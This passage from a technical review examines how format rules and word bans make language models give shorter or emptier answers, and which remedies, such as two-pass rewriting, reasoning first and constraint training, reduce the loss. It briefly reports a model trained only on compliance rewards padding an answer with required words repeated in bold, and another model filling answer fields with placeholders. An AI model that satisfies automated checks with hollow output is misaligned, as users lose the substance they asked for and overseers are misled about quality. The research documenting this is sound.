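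GPT-5.4 nano is an exception to the rule that enforcement matters little. Its accuracy on the mathematics questions fell by 59 percentage points when the program enforced XML. Its output shrank from 130–200 tokens to 50–90, and it often filled the answer field with a placeholder such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." With the same prompt and enforcement, the older GPT-5 nano scored 86.7%, while GPT-5.4 nano scored 29.5%.

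Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI trained the newer model mainly on enforced JSON and that this training didn't carry over to other formats. If they are right, the model is one of the closest commercial parallels to template dependence, since it does well in a familiar format and gives a minimal answer in others. But the training data aren't public, and the problem appeared only when the program restricted the output.

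### Why correct answers don't settle the matter

Lee and colleagues showed the resistance of closed models only on questions with a checkable answer. The result looks encouraging, but a model can lose half of its explanation and still choose the right option.

They did test open-ended writing, with GPT-5.2 judging answers to 500 tasks. Among the closed models, they report results only for GPT-5 nano, which is also the one that lost accuracy when asked for a format. A request for LaTeX lowered its writing score by 4.8 points, from 61.7. The loss was still 4.0 points after the researchers removed the LaTeX commands, so the judge wasn't just reacting to unfamiliar markup. Qwen3-8B lost 13.7 points with the commands and 10.1 without them.

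It is not known whether the three more resistant models would also keep their writing quality. They are small versions too, and the authors warn that four closed models from three providers are too few for general conclusions.

Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues note that GPT-4o-mini's large loss under word bans contrasts with the resistance Lee and colleagues found. But the two papers have no closed model in common, so the contrast could come from the models, the rules or the scoring. A June 2026 study helps here because it asked GPT-4o-mini for JSON.

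### When a longer form is the problem

Fan (2026) argues in *Capacity, Not Format* that a format does harm when a model has little capacity to spare. To write valid JSON, the model has to keep track of brackets, quotation marks and fields while it solves the problem. On this view, a strong model can manage both, but a model near its limit makes reasoning mistakes.

The study includes a control that Lee and colleagues lacked, a prompt that asked for nearly the same items as the JSON prompt but in ordinary text. The control helps separate the effect of the format from any harm caused by a longer prompt that asks for more things. Fan's JSON prompt asked for a restatement of the problem, the known values, a strategy, possible pitfalls, each step with a check, and a final verification. A third prompt only told the model to think step by step. The table shows accuracy on 100 difficult mathematics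 problems, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Step by step | Detailed prose | Detailed JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o | 56.2% | not reported | 44.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

GPT-4o-mini lost about 9 points from the extra demands even when it answered in prose, and another 19 when it had to answer in JSON. It never reached the limit on answer length, and raising that limit barely helped. This is good evidence that producing the detailed JSON form itself lowered performance.

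Haiku's result is weaker evidence against JSON than it appears, because nearly half of its JSON answers hit the limit of 2,048 tokens and almost all of those were wrong. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, its JSON accuracy rose to 84.0%, above the 80.7% for detailed prose. The prose answers appear to have had the lower limit, so some of them may have been cut off too. A fair comparison would raise the limit for both, and might show that JSON lowers Haiku's accuracy no more than the extra questions do.

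The token limit also helps explain why Haiku did badly here but well in *The Format Tax*, which allowed 8,192 tokens and used a form for mathematics with two fields, one for reasoning and one for the answer. Fan tried a similarly simple form, and none of the four models lost more than a point compared with thinking step by step. GPT-4o-mini scored 58.3% with the simple form and 59.0% without it.

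The model that lost 31% of its comprehensiveness under word bans lost almost no accuracy when simply asked for JSON. Its accuracy also held up well when Jehu-Appiah banned filler words. We can't conclude that word bans are worse than format requests, because the questions were different. But a model's accuracy under one of these rules is a poor guide to how much it will explain under another.

### A small loss for Claude Opus 4.7

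Fan also tested a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7, on 133 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. It solved 96.2% when thinking step by step and 91.0% when answering in JSON, a loss of 5.3 points. Fan presents this as evidence that frontier closed models are also affected.

The evidence is weak. Opus solved ten problems only without JSON and three only with it. If JSON made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 9% of the time. On GPQA-Diamond, the loss with JSON was 4.0 points, which could also be due to chance. Pooling the two sets gives a significant result (p = 0.024), but Fan chose this analysis after seeing the data, and the result is no longer significant when a third, much harder set is added.

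Fan reports no prose control for Opus, so the loss, even if it is real, could come from the longer instructions. The loss also conflicts with Fan's advice that a format is safe when a model solves more than 90% of the problems without it, since Opus solved 96%. Either the advice doesn't hold for Opus or the loss is mostly noise.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 93% with the detailed JSON form in one experiment, but 60% and 63% when Fan repeated that condition later. Its scores in the other conditions stayed stable. Fan attributes the drop to a change in how the provider runs the model and rules out an effect of the format. But even if the provider's change caused the drop, users of the detailed form would still lose about a third of their correct answers. A company that relies on a commercial model would therefore have to repeat its tests from time to time.

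### The gap for newer models

As of early October 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of how much a 2026 frontier model leaves out of an explanation when the prompt bans a word or punctuation mark. The same is true of reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge other models' answers but didn't test Claude's own answers.

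The closest study, *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026), tests 15 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each prompt gives a topic and between one and twelve rules, drawn from 36 types. Some rules forbid a letter or a word, and others set features such as the number of paragraphs or the length of each word. A program checks whether the response follows each rule.

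| Model | Share of individual rules obeyed | Share of answers that obey every rule | Number of rules at which fewer than half of answers obey them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 79.8% | 64.2% | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 67.0% | 49.6% | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42.1% | 39.4% | 4 |

Gemini's figures may be too low because it put its answers between the two required tags only 47% of the time. When it didn't, the program checked the whole response, which could include the model's working.

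The results show that strong models still find it difficult to follow many rules at once. They don't show what the answers lose by following them, because the program gives full marks to any essay that obeys the rules, even an empty-sounding one. Models might do better on this test by writing less, since a short text has fewer places to break a ban. Vasileva has released the models' outputs, so another researcher could take the prompts with a single ban, generate answers to the same topics without it, and compare the content of the two sets. This would be an easy first look at the newer models, although some of the rules also fix the length.

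The evidence on reasoning models is only suggestive. *Don't Say It!* found that reasoning made GPT-OSS-20B much better at avoiding the forbidden words but didn't consistently make its descriptions easier to guess. In the writing test in *The Format Tax*, GPT-5 nano wrote better with reasoning on, but a request for LaTeX lowered its score by 7.9 points, compared with 4.8 with reasoning off. Reasoning evidently helps a model follow a rule, but it may not make the answer fuller. Llama and Qwen could write much longer answers under a ban when they had a draft to revise, and a reasoning model could in principle write that draft before it answers. Testers can easily check whether an open model does this without being asked, by reading its reasoning to see whether it plans a full answer or decides to keep it short.

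## Reducing the loss

Anyone who writes prompts can try the simplest remedies, but others require control over the model's training or the software around it. Of all these remedies, researchers have tested only two-pass generation on response collapse itself.

| Remedy | Who can use it | What researchers have measured |
|---|---|---|
| Apply the rule after the model has answered | Application developers | Nothing published |
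| Ask for a full answer alongside the rule | Anyone | Nothing published |
| Write freely, then rewrite | Anyone | Length under word bans; accuracy and writing quality under format requests |
| Reason before answering | Anyone with a suitable model | Accuracy and writing quality under format requests; compliance |
| Train on varied constraints | Model developers | Compliance and general answer quality |
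| Preserve variety in training | Model developers | Variety and general answer quality |

### Changing the rule or the prompt

The easiest option is to remove the rule from the prompt and apply it with a script. If an operator doesn't want answers to begin with "Certainly!", a short script can delete the word from the finished answer. The model never receives the instruction, so the instruction can't shorten the answer. A script can also strip bold text or turn most semicolons into full stops. It can't rewrite an answer to avoid commas or to use a hedged style, because that requires new sentences. When a script fails, it usually leaves a visible mistake, such as a sentence that starts with a lowercase letter.

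If the rule has to stay in the prompt, the next thing to try is adding a sentence such as "Cover the topic as fully as you would without this rule." No published study appears to have tested this with a word ban in a single pass. The sentence should help most if the model treats a ban as a request for brevity. It adds about a dozen tokens to the prompt, plus any extra length in the answer. A word target is easier to check, but a model can reach it by padding, so the tester should count the points in the answer as well as the words.

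Lee and colleagues tried to reduce the loss from format requests by adding a formal description of the format, worked examples, or both to the prompt. Most of the loss remained, which is a reason not to rely on wording alone. But their additions explained the format better and didn't ask for more content, so the results don't show whether asking for a full answer would work.

### Writing first and rewriting afterwards

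In two-pass generation, the first call contains only the question. If the system prompt contains the rule, the operator has to remove the rule for this call, or the draft may already leave out content. The second call contains the question, the draft, the rule and an instruction to keep every point in the draft.

When words were banned, responses produced in two passes kept between 59% and 96% of their usual length, depending on the model. Lee and colleagues provide broader evidence from format requests. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with answering freely. Separate reasoning was turned off.

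| Model | Science, one pass | Science, two passes | Mathematics, one pass | Mathematics, two passes | Logic, one pass | Logic, two passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | −6 | +1 | −7 | +2 | −7 | +1 |
| Qwen3-8B | −5 | +7 | −8 | −1 | −11 | +1 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | −2 | +8 | −5 | +3 | +3 | +1 |
| Olmo 3 7B | −5 | +4 | −7 | +1 | −4 | +2 |
| SmolLM3 3B | +3 | +4 | −10 | 0 | −6 | +1 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | −8 | −7 | −6 | +1 | +1 | +5 |

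Using two passes significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 combinations of model, task and format, and significantly worsened it in two. Many of the two-pass scores are higher than the scores for free answers. Reformatting a finished answer shouldn't make it more accurate, so the second pass probably corrected some mistakes or made the final answer easier for the scoring program to find. Having the model rewrite its answer in plain text would show how much of the gain comes from revisiting the answer.

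The results for open-ended writing are more relevant to the problem of thin explanations. When the researchers asked for LaTeX, two passes reduced Qwen3-8B's loss of writing quality from 13.7 points to 6.1 and GPT-5 nano's from 4.8 to 1.5.

We can estimate the compute needed from the average lengths of Llama's answers with and without the comma ban. The estimate below uses assumed prompt lengths and assumes that the rewrite is as long as the draft.

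| Method | Input tokens | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One pass with the ban | 30 | 297 |
| Two passes, draft | 20 | 685 |
| Two passes, rewrite | 745 | 685 |

If an output token costs five times as much as an input token, two passes cost about five times as much as the thin answer and 2.2 times as much as a single unrestricted answer. The second comparison is fairer for someone who wants the full content. The user also has to wait for the whole draft before the rewrite begins.

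If a program can check the rule, the system could skip the second pass whenever the draft already complies. With a semicolon ban, for example, if 30% of drafts contained a semicolon, the average output would be 1.3 drafts, or about 890 tokens. Skipping the pass would save almost nothing under a comma ban, because nearly every long draft contains a comma.

A failed rewrite either breaks the rule or drops content. A program can detect a broken rule, and comparing the rewrite with the draft reveals missing content.

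### Letting the model reason first

A reasoning model can work on the content before it starts the visible answer, so it needs only one call. In the experiments by Lee and colleagues, switching reasoning on significantly improved accuracy in 43 of the 72 combinations, but significantly worsened it in 11, eight of which involved logic puzzles. With reasoning on, a format request lowered average accuracy by no more than three points for any model and task.

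The models' reasoning changed little when the prompt asked for a format. Across questions, its length correlated at 0.72 with its length when the models answered freely, and at most 3% of its sentences mentioned the format. The models apparently solved the problem much as usual and dealt with the format afterwards.

Reasoning helped less with writing. Qwen3-8B still lost 11.9 points with reasoning on, compared with 13.7 without it, and GPT-5 nano's loss grew. This is probably because solving a mathematical problem in advance produces the content of the answer, whereas a plan for an essay may contain only its headings. Combining reasoning with two passes reduced GPT-5 nano's loss to 1.1 points, but increased SmolLM3's from 6.5 to 12.9.

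Reasoning can also make a model worse at following the rule. In *When Thinking Fails*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked models to reason step by step before answering the prompts in IFEval. Compliance fell in 13 of 14 models. The researchers read the answers and found commas in tasks that forbade them and extra explanations that broke other rules. But reasoning sometimes helped with rules about wording, such as using a rare letter a certain number of times.

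They then tried four ways to recover the lost compliance. The table shows the percentage of IFEval constraints that three of the models satisfied.

| Method | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No step-by-step reasoning | 75.2 | 63.6 | 90.6 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 59.0 | 57.7 | 90.2 |
| Reasoning, with corrected examples in the prompt | 36.8 | 63.4 | 89.3 |
| Reasoning, then a second call to check and revise | 65.1 | 74.3 | 92.1 |
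| Model decides whether to reason | 59.0 | 59.7 | 90.4 |
| Trained classifier decides whether to reason | 69.7 | 68.8 | 90.4 |

Li and colleagues recommend the classifier as the most consistent method, although it must be trained separately for each model. They compare each method with step-by-step reasoning, which makes the methods look better than they are. On IFEval, 10 of the 13 models in their detailed results followed instructions more often with no reasoning than with the classifier. The second call to check and revise the answer helped the stronger models most, but it made 10 of 14 models worse on a benchmark of more complex instructions.

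The researchers suggest that reasoning draws attention away from the constraint. In a small Qwen model, attention to the constraint's tokens fell more when reasoning hurt compliance. Qi and colleagues found more attention to the constraint when a model failed the task itself. The two findings are compatible, since a model could attend too little to either the constraint or the problem, but neither shows that attention caused the failure.

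Most of these results come from ordinary models that the researchers told to reason. Models trained to reason lost less. DeepSeek-R1 satisfied 83.3% of the constraints and its non-reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-V3, satisfied 85.2%, though the two also differ in other training. *Don't Say It!* even found that reasoning made models much better at avoiding forbidden words. For a rule that a program can check, the safest approach is to let the model reason, check its final answer with the program, and ask for a revision only if the answer breaks the rule.

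### Training on varied constraints without rewarding empty answers

A developer could train the model to give full answers even under a ban, so that users don't need a second pass. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues suggest training with a wide range of constraints on surface form, but they didn't test this.

A developer can build the examples by generating an answer to each question, rewriting it to follow the rule, and checking the result. The model is then trained to produce the rewrite directly from the question and the rule. In some examples, the rule should ban a word that the original answer doesn't contain, and the answer should stay unchanged. These examples would teach the model that a ban isn't a request for brevity. The developer has to run the rewriting step only once per example, but also has to check that the rewrites keep the content of the original answers.

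Keeping only examples that pass a compliance check isn't enough, because such a filter favours easy cases. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) sampled answers from five models to prompts with up to five constraints. Among the answers that satisfied every constraint, 54% came from prompts with one constraint and only 2% from prompts with five. The filter could also favour short answers. Matching the lengths of constrained and unconstrained examples would counteract that bias.

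In their main experiment, Pyatkin and colleagues rewarded a model only for compliance. They took an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model that had already gone through SFT and DPO and trained it with reinforcement learning, using programs to check the constraints. They then tested it on IFEval, on their own IFBench, which has 58 constraints not used in the training, and on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general answer quality.

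| Reward | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Compliance only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Compliance and general quality | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

The AlpacaEval 2 score fell by more than a third after compliance training, although the paper says that the training "slightly harms" other results such as this one. In an extreme example, the prompt asked how a flower shop should price its pots, and also required certain words and a minimum length. The model filled its answer with the required words, repeated in bold.

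The combined reward adds a check by a reward model. An answer that breaks the rules gets no bonus. For a compliant answer with a compliance reward V, the total is

V + 1 if the reward model's score is above 7, and V − 0.5 otherwise.

This restored most of the general quality but removed most of the improvement on unfamiliar constraints. The two runs used different settings, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests a trade-off between general quality and following unfamiliar constraints.

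The rule may also be too weak to prevent response collapse. Every compliant answer above 7 gets the same bonus, so there is no added reward for making a passable answer fuller. The reward model also scores each answer alone, a method that detected only a small part of the loss under word bans. A better reward might compare the constrained answer with the model's unconstrained answer and count the points that both contain. No published study appears to have tried this.

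Variety in the training constraints improved compliance. Training on up to five or six constraints per prompt worked better than training on fewer, even though the test prompts had at most three. For numerical constraints, such as a maximum number of sentences, training on a wider range of values than the test used worked as well as training on the test's range, and often better. A developer should therefore train on many kinds of ban and keep some out of training for the final test. Otherwise, the model may learn to write full answers when commas are banned but still give thin ones when colons are banned.

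After training on ordinary prompts, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct satisfied 45.9% of the IFBench constraints when it answered directly and 71.7% when it revised an existing answer. Adding revision tasks to the training raised these figures to 54.8% and 72.9%. On IFEval's more familiar constraints, however, the model trained on ordinary prompts did slightly worse when revising than when answering directly, so revising doesn't always help.

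Reinforcement learning needs some good answers to reinforce, and a developer can check for them by sampling each prompt many times. *VerIF* (2025) sampled up to 64 answers per IFEval prompt from two models, and the share of prompts with at least one compliant answer was over 20% higher with 64 samples than with one. For response collapse, a developer could count the prompts that have at least one answer that is both compliant and full. If almost none do, the developer should train on rewritten examples before using reinforcement learning.

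### Keeping other formats available

Training that preserves variety could help if response collapse comes from having too few good formats. The most relevant evidence for SFT is in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Klypa and Cherednichenko, 2026), which attributes the loss of variety to the model neglecting rare patterns in the fine-tuning examples and forgetting some of what it learned in pretraining.

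Focal loss addresses the neglect of rare patterns. It multiplies each token's usual loss by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability the model already gives the correct token. With γ = 2, the factor is 0.01 for a token at 90% probability and 0.81 for one at 10%, so training concentrates on less probable tokens. GEM, an earlier method, addresses forgetting by putting less pressure on the model to become certain. The paper's own method, TOFU, combines focal loss and GEM. The table shows the paper's results for OLMo 2 13B on a set of short open-ended prompts. Lower overlap means that the answers share fewer words and phrases.

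| Training | Overlap between answers (0–100) | Judged quality (0–5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9 | 3.8 |
| Standard SFT | 45.0 | 4.3 |
| Focal loss | 29.0 | 4.2 |
| GEM | 27.0 | 4.1 |
| TOFU | 21.3 | 4.1 |
| λ-PR | 3.2 | 2.3 |

TOFU kept much more variety than standard SFT with little loss of quality. λ-PR, another earlier method, produced the most varied answers, but they were poor, so variety alone can't show whether such a method works well. The quality scores covered coherence, consistency and fluency, but not how thoroughly an answer treated its topic. Klypa and Cherednichenko leave open whether the extra variety persists after later reinforcement learning.

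Preference training can remove that variety again. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a proposal to split the KL penalty into an entropy term, which rewards variety, and a cross-entropy term, which keeps the model close to the reference model. If η is the weight of the entropy term and β that of the other, the optimum becomes

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(β/η) · exp(r(x, y)/η)

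When η equals β, this is the ordinary formula. In the earlier invented example, with β at 0.1, the list got 81% of the probability, the essay 18% and the short paragraph 0.4%. Raising η to 0.2 changes these to 65%, 31% and 4%. This makes the essay more likely, but it also makes the short paragraph about ten times as likely as before. A general bonus for variety can therefore preserve minimal answers along with good alternatives.

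*Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a more selective method. For each prompt, the developer samples several answers and sets a reward threshold. The preferred example is the most unusual answer above the threshold, and the rejected one is the least unusual answer below it. Training then proceeds as in DPO. This could favour a good essay over another list, provided the reward model gives thin answers low scores.

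*Spectrum Tuning* (2025) measures how well a model adapts its predictions to information in the prompt, which is closer to flexibility. On free-text tasks not used in training, models trained with its method matched the base model in 28 of 33 comparisons, did better in four and worse in one. Ordinary instruction-tuned models adapted poorly. The result is promising for unusual formats, but it doesn't show whether a model trained this way would write a full answer under a ban.

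### Two untested interventions

Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues propose intervening in a model's middle layers, where their probes predicted answer length best. For example, a developer might add a vector that moves the hidden state towards the one for a long answer. Nobody appears to have tested this against response collapse. The probes may have detected the ban rather than a planned answer length, in which case adding the vector could simply make the model ignore the ban. A trial would therefore have to measure compliance with the ban as well as the content of the answers.

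Another untested idea is to block tokens during reinforcement learning. The training program could block commas or heading markers in some of the sampled answers and reward the model for covering the topic anyway. The model would then practise alternatives to its usual format. The developer would have to calculate the training update from the probabilities after blocking, since the answers were sampled from those. If the instruction causes the loss, this training might not help, because it would never teach the model how to respond to a ban in the prompt.

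### An acceptance test for a deployed system

Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues advise operators to test the rules they impose and to compare answers in pairs. A small test needs about 40 real questions that call for answers of several paragraphs, the system prompt as users will encounter it, and a copy of that prompt without the rule being tested.

1. Generate three answers to each question without the rule and one with it. If the system uses a remedy, such as a second pass, include it in the answer with the rule.
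2. List the points that the first two unrestricted answers have in common.
3. Count how many of these points appear in the third unrestricted answer and how many appear in the restricted one.
4. Have a judge compare the third unrestricted answer with the restricted one in both orders, counting a split decision as half a win. Ask people to check a sample.
5. Check that the restricted answer follows the rule.

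The third unrestricted answer shows how much content changes by chance. If it contains 80% of the common points and the restricted answer contains 78%, the rule has probably done little harm. If the restricted answer contains 50%, the rule has removed more than a third of the content that the model would normally repeat.

The result is concerning if the judge prefers the unrestricted answer in at least 27 of the 40 comparisons, which would rarely happen by chance. If it does but the restricted answer still contains the common points, the judge's preference may reflect length or layout, and the decision should rest on the human sample. If the points are missing as well, the system fails the test.

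The operator should decide in advance how much loss is acceptable. For some uses, the average loss is the wrong measure because one kind of failure is reason enough not to deploy the model. An example is a medical assistant that normally tells people when to seek urgent care but omits this when given a rule about tone.
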